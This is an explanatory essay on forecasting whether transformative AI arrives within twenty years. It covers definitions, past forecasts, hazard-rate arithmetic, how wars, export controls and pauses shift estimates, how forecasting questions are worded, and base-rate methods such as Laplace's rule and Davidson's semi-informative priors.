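# Forecasting whether transformative AI arrives within twenty years, and accounting for politics and war in the estimate

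## What is being forecast, and why twenty years

Transformative AI is AI that causes a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since at least 2016, forecasters have estimated the probability that it will arrive within a fixed period, often twenty years. A typical forecast has the form "a 20% chance by 2043".

People who want this forecast usually have a decision to make, such as how much of a charity's budget should go to reducing the risks of AI. They need an estimate that accounts for politics as well as research, because a war can cut off the supply of chips and a government can restrict AI development or fund more of it. Some forecasters include the chance of such events and others assume they won't happen, so two forecasters can publish different numbers without disagreeing about the technology.

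### Transformative AI and AGI

Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that now goes by the name Coefficient Giving. The comparison with the two revolutions was his rough definition. Because it leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a more detailed one, under which an AI system is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

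- It could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at about the cost of a human worker, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

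Open Philanthropy later published a note to explain that the bar is higher than most readers had thought. They had taken the phrase to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business writing. The note included a chart of six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, on which the change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars. According to the note, the full impact doesn't have to arrive within the forecast period, as long as developments in AI make it more or less inevitable by then. Similarly, the industrial revolution may have been bound to run its course by 1810, when most of its effects were still to come.

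Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at or above human level. The term describes the range of a system's abilities, while "transformative" describes its effect on the world. An AI might read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments so well that technology advances as fast as it did in the industrial revolution, yet be unable to manage a shop or teach a class. Karnofsky would count it as transformative, but it would not be AGI. An AGI might also not be transformative, at least for a while, if a government built it and kept it in a military laboratory where it changed very little.

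The forecast date depends heavily on the milestone chosen. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. Published estimates now range from mid-2027 to 2116. The mid-2027 date comes from one extrapolation by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, for an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a median of 2050 for AGI. Different definitions explain part of the gap, but Sarma and colleagues note that people who share a definition, an employer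 and the same data still reach very different conclusions.

### The 2036 and 2043 questions

In a 2016 post, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within the next twenty years, by 2036, at 10% or more. He held that view with moderate confidence, and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would yield an estimate of at least 1%. These lower bounds were enough to decide whether Open Philanthropy should make the risks of advanced AI a major priority that year.

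Karnofsky based the number on three kinds of evidence. A 2014 survey of leading AI researchers implied a 10% chance of human-level AI within the period, but he suspected that most respondents had answered without much thought. Estimates of the brain's processing power suggested that affordable computers might match it soon or had already done so, but that is little evidence that anyone knows how to program them. He gave the most weight to long conversations with the researchers Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were listing the "core open problems" in AI, the kinds of reasoning that nobody had yet reproduced. The list did not look especially long, and many of the problems seemed likely to share solutions. He thought that deep learning, plus perhaps one to three further breakthroughs of similar scope, might be enough.

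He listed most of this procedure's weaknesses himself. The advisers were his friends, early in their careers, and not a representative sample. Readers could not check the conversations. He also wrote that there was "no solid basis" for estimating the likelihood at all, and defended the 10% by saying he could find no good justification for going lower. He did not list war or regulation among his inputs, although the claim was about what would actually happen by 2036.

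The year 2043 entered the discussion in September 2022, when Nick Beckstead announced a prize competition on behalf of the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund put the chance of AGI by 1 January 2043 at 20%. It offered $500,000 for a published analysis that moved its estimate down to 10% or up to 45%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. Beckstead explained that the 20% represented his personal betting odds, meaning that he would be about equally willing to take either side of a bet at those odds. The figure did not come from a tested statistical model.

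His definition of AGI was unusual. He asked readers to imagine a world in which, for any job a human can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. He would count AGI as developed once AI systems powered a transformation as profound as that world would undergo, even if they could not do every job. This definition is close to Karnofsky's transformative AI, which matters when comparing the 20% with other AGI forecasts.

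FTX filed for bankruptcy before the competition closed, and the fund's staff resigned. Open Philanthropy (2023) then ran a smaller successor contest, with $225,000 in prizes and the same closing date for the forecast. This time AGI meant AI that people can "quickly and affordably" train to do almost any task of economic or strategic value, for no more than about the cost of a human worker. The judges were all employees of the organisation and shared a large body of research, yet their disclosed starting probabilities ran from about 10% to about 45%, the same figures as the two thresholds for the Future Fund's half-million-dollar prizes.

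Karnofsky's window has fewer than ten years left, and the 2043 window has about sixteen. A twenty-year window that opens today, in December 2026, closes in December 2046. "Within twenty years" can therefore mean by 2036 or by 2046, depending on when the forecast was made, so the year of a forecast matters as much as its percentage.

### Probabilities, medians and yearly rates

A forecast of this kind gives the probability that transformative AI will arrive by a certain date. Forecasters often give probabilities for several dates, which form a curve that never falls as the dates get later. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky gave a little more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The median date is when the curve crosses 50%, in this case 2060. It is not a prediction that transformative AI will arrive in that year, since the same forecast gives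 about a one-in-ten chance that it arrives within fifteen years and about a one-in-three chance that it does not arrive this century.

A conditional probability is the chance of one event on the assumption that another happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 20% chance to a war over Taiwan in the next twenty years. She thinks transformative AI has a 40% chance of arriving in that time if the war happens and a 65% chance if it does not. To get the overall chance, she weights each case by its likelihood:

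0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.60

Her forecast is 60%. If she published only the 65%, it would be a forecast for a world without the war, and readers could not tell that from the number.

Published figures also have conditions that are easy to miss. The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's overall estimate for AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%.

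The last tool is the hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. A 60% chance over twenty years does not mean 3% a year. At 3% a year, the chance of getting through twenty years without the event is 0.97 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 54%, which leaves only a 46% chance that it happens. The correct rate *h* solves the equation

1 − (1 − *h*)²⁰ = 0.60

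and comes to about 4.5% a year. The table gives the same conversion for Karnofsky's 10% floor, the Future Fund's 20% and the highest figure on the Open Philanthropy panel, on the assumption that the rate never changes.

| Chance within 20 years | Yearly hazard rate | Chance within the first 10 years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 5% | 132 |
| 20% | 1.1% | 11% | 62 |
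| 45% | 2.9% | 26% | 23 |
| 60% | 4.5% | 37% | 15 |

A forecaster can use a hazard rate to bring an old forecast up to date. Suppose that in September 2022 someone gave a 20% chance of AGI by January 2043, and has since learned only that it has not arrived. At the same yearly rate, that person should now say about 16% for January 2043, because four of the years have passed without AGI, and about 20% for the end of 2046. If they now say 40% for January 2043, the rise from 16% to 40% has to come from news.

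Few forecasters believe that the rate is constant. Karnofsky's 2021 figures imply a hazard of about 0.7% a year up to 2036, then 2.4% a year until 2060, then 1% a year for the rest of the century. Beckstead gave the years just ahead about twice as much weight as those at the end of the century, because he expected hardware and algorithms to keep improving over the coming decades and was less sure that they would do so for many decades after that. He thought that AGI, if it is possible at all, was most likely to arrive during the period of rapid growth.

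### How politics can change the number

A political shock is a war, law, treaty, trade restriction or government decision that changes the pace of AI development. In a forecast, it raises or lowers the hazard rate for some years.

The most direct way war or politics could delay transformative AI is through a loss of chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* describes how heavily the American AI industry depends on Taiwan. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, relies on 150 suppliers there for its next-generation platform alone, so a conflict in the Taiwan Strait would disrupt most of the industry at once. Government decisions can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. In November 2026, after the United States began requiring export licences for advanced chips going to several South-east Asian countries, Nvidia told its manufacturing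 partners to stop shipping servers to four of them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026).

AI developers can also run short of money. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expects the large technology firms that own most data centres to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's amount, and warned that financing on this scale makes the financial system more vulnerable. A war or a change in banking rules could make lenders pull back. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the delay to AI progress if spending on compute, the computing power for training and running AI, grows more slowly. Under OpenAI's own spending projections,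 in which growth slows from about 2028, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at its past rate. The model assumes that compute limits research progress, so the delay would be shorter if AI systems could speed up AI research without extra hardware.

Legal limits apply directly to developers. For instance, a law might forbid training a model above a certain size without a licence. The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasting model partly to estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development.

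A deliberate pause is the simplest case to calculate. If governments or companies agree to stop frontier development completely for two years, and work then resumes at the old pace, eighteen of the twenty years remain for development and a 60% forecast falls to 56%. A five-year halt would lower the same 60% forecast to 50%. These figures somewhat overstate the effect of a pause if researchers keep having ideas and chipmakers keep building during it, since progress could then be faster afterward than it was before.

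Politics can also bring the date forward. In AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, the Chinese state merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and makes it a high priority to get them compute. The group now considers that prediction wrong because it thinks it would probably have heard about the merger by now. But if such a state programme doubled the yearly hazard rate for five years, the 60% forecast would rise to about 69%.

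## Writing the question, and deciding whether political disruption counts

Small differences in the wording of a forecasting question can move the answer by decades. In the autumn of 2025, Metaculus, a website that pools its members' forecasts, had three questions open on advanced AI. The combined estimate was October 2027 on Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), June 2033 on a companion question with harder tests, and September 2043 on Aldred and Barnett's *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023). Only 164 people had answered the transformative AI question, while about 1,700 or more had answered each of the others, so part of the spread may come from differences in who answered.

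Anyone who writes a forecasting question about transformative AI must decide whether the AI has to be in use or only exist, how much it may cost, whether it has to do physical work, when the period ends, who judges the result, and what forecasters should assume about politics.

### What the AI must do, and at what cost

Open Philanthropy's 2043 essay contest asked for the probability that AGI is "developed" by the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, took this to mean that the AI must already be deployed at scale. They reasoned that the organisation cared about threats to human survival, and that a definition based on AI doing ordinary work at ordinary wages only makes sense if the threat comes from AI doing that work at scale. But the word "developed" suggests that deployment isn't required, since a company can develop a system years before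 anyone builds enough chips and power stations to run it everywhere.

The choice has a large effect on their result. They multiplied the chances of ten steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones succeed, and arrived at 0.4%. Three of the steps follow from the requirements on deployment, cost and physical work:

- They gave a 46% chance to a large enough increase in the production of chips and power.
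- They gave 16%, their lowest figure, to a running cost below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker.
- They gave 60% to cheap and capable robots.

Without these three, the estimates for the other seven steps multiply to about 9%, close to the 10% at the bottom of the contest judges' range. The comparison is rough, because an easier milestone would also change some of those seven estimates.

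Other forecasters use different cost limits. The Forecasting Research Institute allows its AGI to cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asking about machines that work "better and more cheaply" than people. A system that costs four times as much as a human professional could therefore count as AGI under the institute's definition but not meet the survey's.

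The definitions also treat physical work differently. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves it out by requiring AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Grace and colleagues asked about every task, including wiring a house. The Metaculus question on general AI has a single robotics test, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold. The system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions.

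### The deadline and the judge

A question can fix a date and ask for a probability, or fix a probability and ask for a date, and the choice affects people's answers. Asking for a date makes it hard to include people who think the event may never happen. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked 170 respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of advanced machine intelligence, and let them tick "never" instead. They left the "never" answers out of the averages. This made little difference to the 50% date, where only seven people had ticked "never", but 28 had ticked it for 90%. A fixed deadline avoids this problem because someone who expects the AI never to arrive can answer 0%.

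Someone also has to decide whether the event has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute considers AGI to exist when more than half of its own panel agrees that it does. Metaculus accepts a public demonstration, a credible statement from the developers, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. The arrival date is the day someone publicly describes the system, so the official date could be years late if a government developed it in secret.

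Metaculus has also changed its criteria. The version on Manifold requires a 90% average on a broad knowledge test and at least 75% in every subject, whereas Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, a copy from February 2026, requires only the 90% average. The change is small, but old and new estimates are for slightly different questions.

A forecasting question can leave almost nothing to judgement. In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill, with three others, agreed the terms of a *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American output per person, adjusted for inflation, is 15% or more above the highest level recorded at least a year earlier. A rebound from a recession doesn't win the bet, because growth counts only from the previous peak. The terms specify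 the official data series and which estimate to use if the result is close, and they provide for a neutral arbiter if there is a dispute. The four-to-one stakes imply a 20% chance of such growth.

The terms are precise, but AI could transform science without raising output enough to meet them by 2033. They also do not require AI to cause the growth, so MacAskill's side would win if a wartime boom of the same size occurred. And they make no exception for political disruption. If a war cut off the supply of chips and growth stayed low, MacAskill's side would still have to pay.

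### What forecasters assume about politics

An undisrupted forecast assumes that no war, ban, deliberate slowdown or similar event interrupts AI development. An all-things-considered forecast accounts for how likely such events are and what effect they would have.

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked for forecasts that assume no major disruption. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Grace and colleagues used the same words before asking about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they define as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom had defined HLMI less strictly, as machines that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human.

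This instruction leaves unclear which events to exclude. A world war would disrupt science, but a treaty against training the largest AI models would leave most of science untouched, so a respondent could reasonably have allowed for one in their forecast. A 2011 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom excluded even less, since it asked people to assume only that no global catastrophe halts progress. All these instructions tend to produce earlier dates, because they exclude events that would delay AI but not a government programme that would speed it up.

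The AI Futures Project used to mix the two kinds of forecast. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* announced that the group's dates would now assume that AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". An appendix explains that the group's supplementary materials had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, while some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed no such slowdowns. Readers therefore cannot tell which kind of forecast the earlier numbers are.

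In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. It defines SAR roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", a narrower condition than the one in August. A war over Taiwan would slow AI development, but not deliberately, and the wording doesn't make clear whether the forecast allows for one. The update also calls its forecasts "all-things-considered", meaning that each author has adjusted the model's output for its known weaknesses, but they are undisrupted forecasts in the sense used here.

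Other questions contain no assumption about politics. Read literally, Open Philanthropy's contest question covers everything that could happen before 2043, although the organisation did not say so explicitly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders read it that way, and five of their ten steps concern delays from regulation, warnings by AI systems, wars, pandemics and depressions. Beckstead and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, described the fund's 20% as fair betting odds. A person who bets on AGI by 2043 loses if a war delays it until 2050, so fair odds must include the chance of such a war.

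The Metaculus question on general AI has no exclusion for political disruption either, and its forecasters seem to understand this. Members list strong American regulation and a Chinese war with Taiwan among the relevant factors. In the February 2026 copy, the war had 83 votes, more than any other factor shown. By December 2026, the forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* stood at April 2030.

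| Forecast | What must happen | Assumption about politics | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical human | No major negative disruption of science | 50% by 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | No major negative disruption of science | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023, occupations | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | None stated | 50% by 2116 |
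| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | AI does nearly all valuable work at human cost, at scale | Disruption included | 0.4% by 2043 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals at non-physical work | None stated, but the date assumes AGI before 2100 | 50% by 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI alone for research | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |
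| Metaculus, December 2026 | One system passes four set tests | None stated | April 2030 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 accounts for only some political disruption. The forecast question doesn't exclude wars or bans, so a war that delayed AGI from 2045 to 2055 would count towards the median. But a catastrophe or lasting ban that prevented AGI for the rest of the century would affect only the separate 80% estimate that AGI arrives before 2100. Quoting 2050 without the 80% therefore leaves out the worst political outcomes.

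### The gap between 2047 and 2116

Two of the dates in the table, one for tasks and a later one for occupations, come from the same survey but are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 researchers about tasks and 774 about occupations. They told both groups to think about "feasibility, not adoption", so the later date doesn't include the time employers would need to adopt the machines. An occupation is a set of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet the gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

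As Grace and colleagues point out, only the tasks question told respondents to assume no major disruption. But the survey can't show that the 69-year gap is the researchers' own estimate of how much war and politics will delay automation, because the two questions differed in other ways too. Before the occupations question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think of the hardest cases. The word "occupation" may also suggest something broader than a list of tasks. No group answered the occupations question with the instruction, or the tasks question without it, so the survey can't separate these effects. Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap".

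The size of the gap suggests that fear of disruption explains at most part of it. On the tasks question, the combined forecast reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so it is probably near 30% in 2037. On the occupations question, it is only 10% in 2037. For disruption to explain the whole difference, the researchers would have to believe that, if the technology would otherwise arrive within fourteen years of the survey, wars, bans and other disasters had about a two-thirds chance of preventing it. Some may have believed this, but that is a very high chance.

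A contributor to the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* suggests that respondents may not have thought very carefully, or may have expected people to prefer a human priest or artist even when a machine is better. Respondents were instructed to ignore any advantage of simply being human, so that preference could have affected their answers only if they overlooked the instruction. A future survey could measure the effect of the no-disruption clause by including it for a random half of each question's respondents.

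### Whether to include political shocks

The main argument for leaving shocks out of a forecast is that the forecast stays testable. Suppose a model predicts how quickly AI will improve at software tasks, and AI then improves more slowly than predicted. If no shock has occurred, the error must lie in the technical assumptions. If the forecast also included a guess about war, it would be harder to tell which part was wrong.

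Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI's progress, so it makes sense to ask them about the technology and to ask other people about political risks such as those around Taiwan. A forecast that assumes no political disruption is also useful to anyone deciding whether to slow AI down, because it describes what happens if nobody does. Lifland and colleagues used their 2027 forecast this way to argue for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

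However, an undisrupted forecast can be scored only if no shock occurs, so a vague condition gives forecasters an easy excuse. If SAR has not arrived by the end of 2027, the people who forecast it could point to any delayed product or new regulation and say that a "substantial" slowdown had occurred.

The argument for including shocks is that people who act on a forecast, such as a charity setting its budget, need the probability for the world they live in. A forecast that assumes no disruption becomes a worse substitute for that probability as the period gets longer. If the chance of a serious disruption were 3% a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one in twenty years would be about 46%. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* makes a similar point about forecasts by the people behind the AI 2027 scenario. While they expected very rapid progress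 around 2027, they could reasonably neglect a war unrelated to AI. Such a war became much more relevant once some of them moved their dates into the 2030s.

Shocks may also become more likely as AI advances. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the chance of regulation to rise sharply once people fear for their jobs, and the chance of war to rise once a country sees a rival about to gain a decisive lead. If they are right, assuming no disruption rules out the most possibilities when transformative AI is close.

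Forecasters can give both an estimate that counts political disruption and one that leaves it out, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders show. The probabilities of their five steps on avoiding disruption multiply to about 38%. With those steps, their estimate is 0.4%, and without them it would be about 1.1%. A reader who thinks they are too worried about war can change the 38% and keep the rest. The Taiwan essay recommends that anyone who leaves shocks out should at least say so clearly and, if the chance of such events is significant, estimate it. Forecasters should always state which kind of estimate they are giving, because readers often can't work it out from the number.

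### A model question in both forms

The question below adapts the first part of Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, the part about AI that can do the work of scientists. The thresholds are only examples.

The question is whether, by 31 December 2046, AI systems will exist that can do all the work of human scientists and engineers in developing major new technologies, without human help and at no more than the cost of a human team. The systems need not be in wide use, and they may direct people or machines to carry out physical laboratory work. Five judges, named in advance, will decide by majority vote before 1 July 2047, and may take secret systems into account if they have good evidence of them. In the **all-things-considered form**, forecasters give the probability that this will happen, including the chance and effect of wars, laws, treaties, trade restrictions, deliberate pauses,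 economic crises and government programmes that speed up AI development. In the **undisrupted form**, they give the probability assuming that, before the systems exist, no war, economic crisis, new government restriction or agreement among developers cuts the world's yearly production of AI chips by more than a quarter or stops the training of the most advanced models for more than six months. They also assume that restrictions already in force today continue. If one of these disruptions happens before the systems exist, the undisrupted form is void.

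A forecaster who answers the version of the question that assumes no disruption should also give the probability that disruption occurs. Without the sentence about existing restrictions, some forecasters would count the American licence requirements for exporting advanced chips as a disruption and forecast as if they didn't exist, while others would assume they remain in place.

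## Starting from base rates

A forecaster can give a first answer to a question about transformative AI without knowing anything about current AI. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past, and adjust it for what is special about the case. Karnofsky gives the example of a founder who believes her start-up will be the next Google. Almost no start-ups become anything like Google, so she needs good evidence that hers is different, and how good it has to be depends on the base rate.

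Transformative AI has never arrived, so forecasters can't calculate a base rate from past cases. They look instead at how long people have tried to build very capable AI and how long other ambitious projects took.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. Dividing sunrises by days gives 100%, even after only three days, when that is far too confident. Laplace assumed that the sun has some fixed but unknown chance *p* of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

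The same reasoning works for a long run of failures. AI research is usually dated from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. Suppose that each year since then has been a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of producing AGI. For a known *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging over all the equally likely values of *p* gives

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1)

In the same way, the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next *m* years all fail, given that *n* years already have. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of success within the next *m* years:

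*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

Seventy years have passed since 1956 without AGI. The chance for the next twenty is therefore 20/91, or about 22%.

The weak point is assuming that every value of *p* is equally likely at the start. This makes the average value 1/2, so in 1956 the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within one year and 91% within ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, as anyone could have known in 1956. Because the rule's estimates start too high, they are still too high after seventy failures.

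Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* illustrates the problem using a building that has stood for a month. Laplace's rule gives it an even chance of falling down within about another month, because the rule doesn't take into account that most buildings stand for years.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

A prior is the probability someone assigns to a claim before looking at a particular body of evidence. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, kept Laplace's method but chose a more realistic prior. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only yearly reports on the number of AI researchers, the compute they use and whether AGI exists yet. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task, but not necessarily physical work, as well as any human and for no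 more money.

His main change was to the first-trial probability, the chance that the first year of effort succeeds. Laplace's rule gives the same results as if the forecaster had already seen one success and one failure before the first real trial. Davidson kept the one imaginary success and added more imaginary failures. With one success and 299 failures, the first-trial probability is 1 in 300, and the chance of AGI in the next twenty years becomes

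20/(299 + 70 + 20) = 20/389 ≈ 5%

The estimate falls from 22% to 5% entirely because of the starting assumption, since both calculations use the same record of seventy failed years.

A low first-trial probability also makes that record matter less. Under Laplace's rule, seventy failures cut the chance of success in the next year from 1 in 2 to 1 in 72. Under Davidson's version, they cut it only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Someone who expected AGI to be hard at the start should not be very surprised that it hasn't arrived. The long wait is therefore a weak argument against AGI in the coming decades, and a forecaster who gives a probability of 1% or less needs another reason.

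Davidson could also vary how quickly the forecaster learns from failure, by changing the number of imaginary successes while keeping the first-trial probability fixed. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1 in 100 and fifty years pass without success. With ten imaginary successes, the estimate for the next year falls only to 1 in 105, which he found too small a change. With a tenth of a success, it falls to 1 in 600, which he found too large a one. He preferred values between a half and one. Within that range, the choice changes his 2036 estimate by less than a percentage point if the first-trial probability is 1 in 300 or lower.

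### Counting researchers and compute

Treating every year as one trial gives 1960 the same weight as 2020, although far more people worked on AI in 2020. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, would get the same result as it did with calendar years. AI research was growing at about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers, so each calendar year contained about two and a half times as many trials as in a typical field. This raised his central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. If growth continues at 11%, the same method gives about 9.5% for the twenty years to the end of 2046.

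A third version defines a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. Davidson therefore had to decide how many doublings of compute should count as one doubling of research. An OpenAI study of image recognition found that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. He thought total research effort had roughly doubled in that period, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute.

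He also assumed that compute would become a hundred times cheaper by 2036, and that the largest training run would then cost between $100 million and $100 billion. After adding estimates based on the computation done by brains and evolution, he got a central figure of 15% for 2036. This version depends on the most guesswork.

Davidson gave a 30% weight to each of the three ways of counting and 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built. He then reduced the weight of the versions that had given the highest probability to AGI before 2020. His overall estimate was an **8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%**. For 2100, it was 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%.

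Davidson also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the probability of it arriving by 2036 would fall to 4.6%, partly because five of the sixteen years would have passed. AGI did not arrive by then, so his central model now gives 4.6% instead of the better-known 8%.

These figures are close to forecasts that assume no disruption. Davidson counts only years of sustained research as trials, so a year in which governments stopped all AI research would not count. The 5% estimate for the next twenty years therefore assumes that research continues throughout. If a halt removed five of those years, the chance would be 15/384, or about 4%. Estimating the probability of such a halt requires separate base rates for wars and technology bans.

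### Other reference classes

A reference class is the group of past cases that a forecaster compares with the present one. Davidson chose 1 in 300 after looking at several reference classes, and he considered all of the arguments fairly weak. The twenty-year figures below come from applying his formula to 2027 through 2046, with one trial per calendar year since 1956.

Davidson gave most weight to the class of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build and that experts consider feasible. A supplement to his report, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists past successes. Nobody had made a controlled flight in a powered aeroplane before 1900, but people landed on the moon in 1969. Steam engines went on sale in 1712 and supplied 80% of America's power by 1860. The average time on the list is 78 years, which on its own would suggest a first-trial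 probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 50. At 1 in 50, the chance of AGI in the next twenty years is about 14%.

But the list contains only successes, so Davidson cut the figure to a third to allow for the projects that failed. AGI may also be harder than anything on the list. He settled on 1 in 300 as a conservative estimate, which gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in the first hundred years of effort and a 5% chance in the next twenty. His suggested lower limit was 1 in 3,000, or about 0.6% over twenty years.

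One base rate is how often technologies arrive when experts think they are possible within decades. The best evidence would be a list of every such technology, including the ones that never worked. Davidson had no such list. He suggested that someone collect bold predictions from 1850 to 1920 and count how many came true.

Davidson used a rough check on his method. Suppose that scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies, and that fewer than one in twenty of these will succeed within a decade. The first-trial probability for a typical one should then be below about 1 in 100, which limits the twenty-year chance to about 11%. If the expected number of successes is half as large, these limits fall to about 1 in 300 and 5%. He put very little trust in the exact numbers, and the count of ten technologies is a guess.

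There have been two economic transitions on the scale of the industrial revolution in about 10,000 years, which gives a probability of 0.4% for a twenty-year period. But Karnofsky pointed out in 2016 that one of them happened within the past 300 years, and one transition in 300 years gives about 6%. Davidson assumed that a transition is more likely in years with more technological progress, and so put the first-trial probability for AGI below 1 in 130. That means at most about 9% over the next twenty years, since the next transition might come from something other than AI.

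Forecasts based on the history of economic growth are even less consistent. Karnofsky cites a model that extrapolates from thousands of years of accelerating growth and predicts explosive growth (more than 30% a year) starting between 2043 and 2065. A twenty-year forecast made now would just reach the beginning of that period. But the world economy has grown at a fairly steady few per cent a year for about two centuries, and extending that trend produces no transition. Karnofsky says this steady growth makes him especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036.

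**Mathematical conjectures.** AGI might depend on one deep insight, as the solution to a famous mathematical problem often does. The research group AI Impacts found that a notable unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. Using this as the first-trial probability gives about an 8% chance of AGI in the next twenty years. Davidson thought this class had the best data but the least convincing comparison with AGI.

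### How much the starting date matters

The choice of 1956 as the starting date is also open to dispute. Davidson considered 2000, roughly when $1 billion could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's. One could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since the first societies, which would put the start at around 5000 BC. The table applies his formula to the twenty years through the end of 2046.

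| First-trial probability | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 5000 BC, adjusted for progress | Start in 5000 BC, all years equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 43% | 22% | 9% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 11% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 300 | 6% | 5% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 0.2% |

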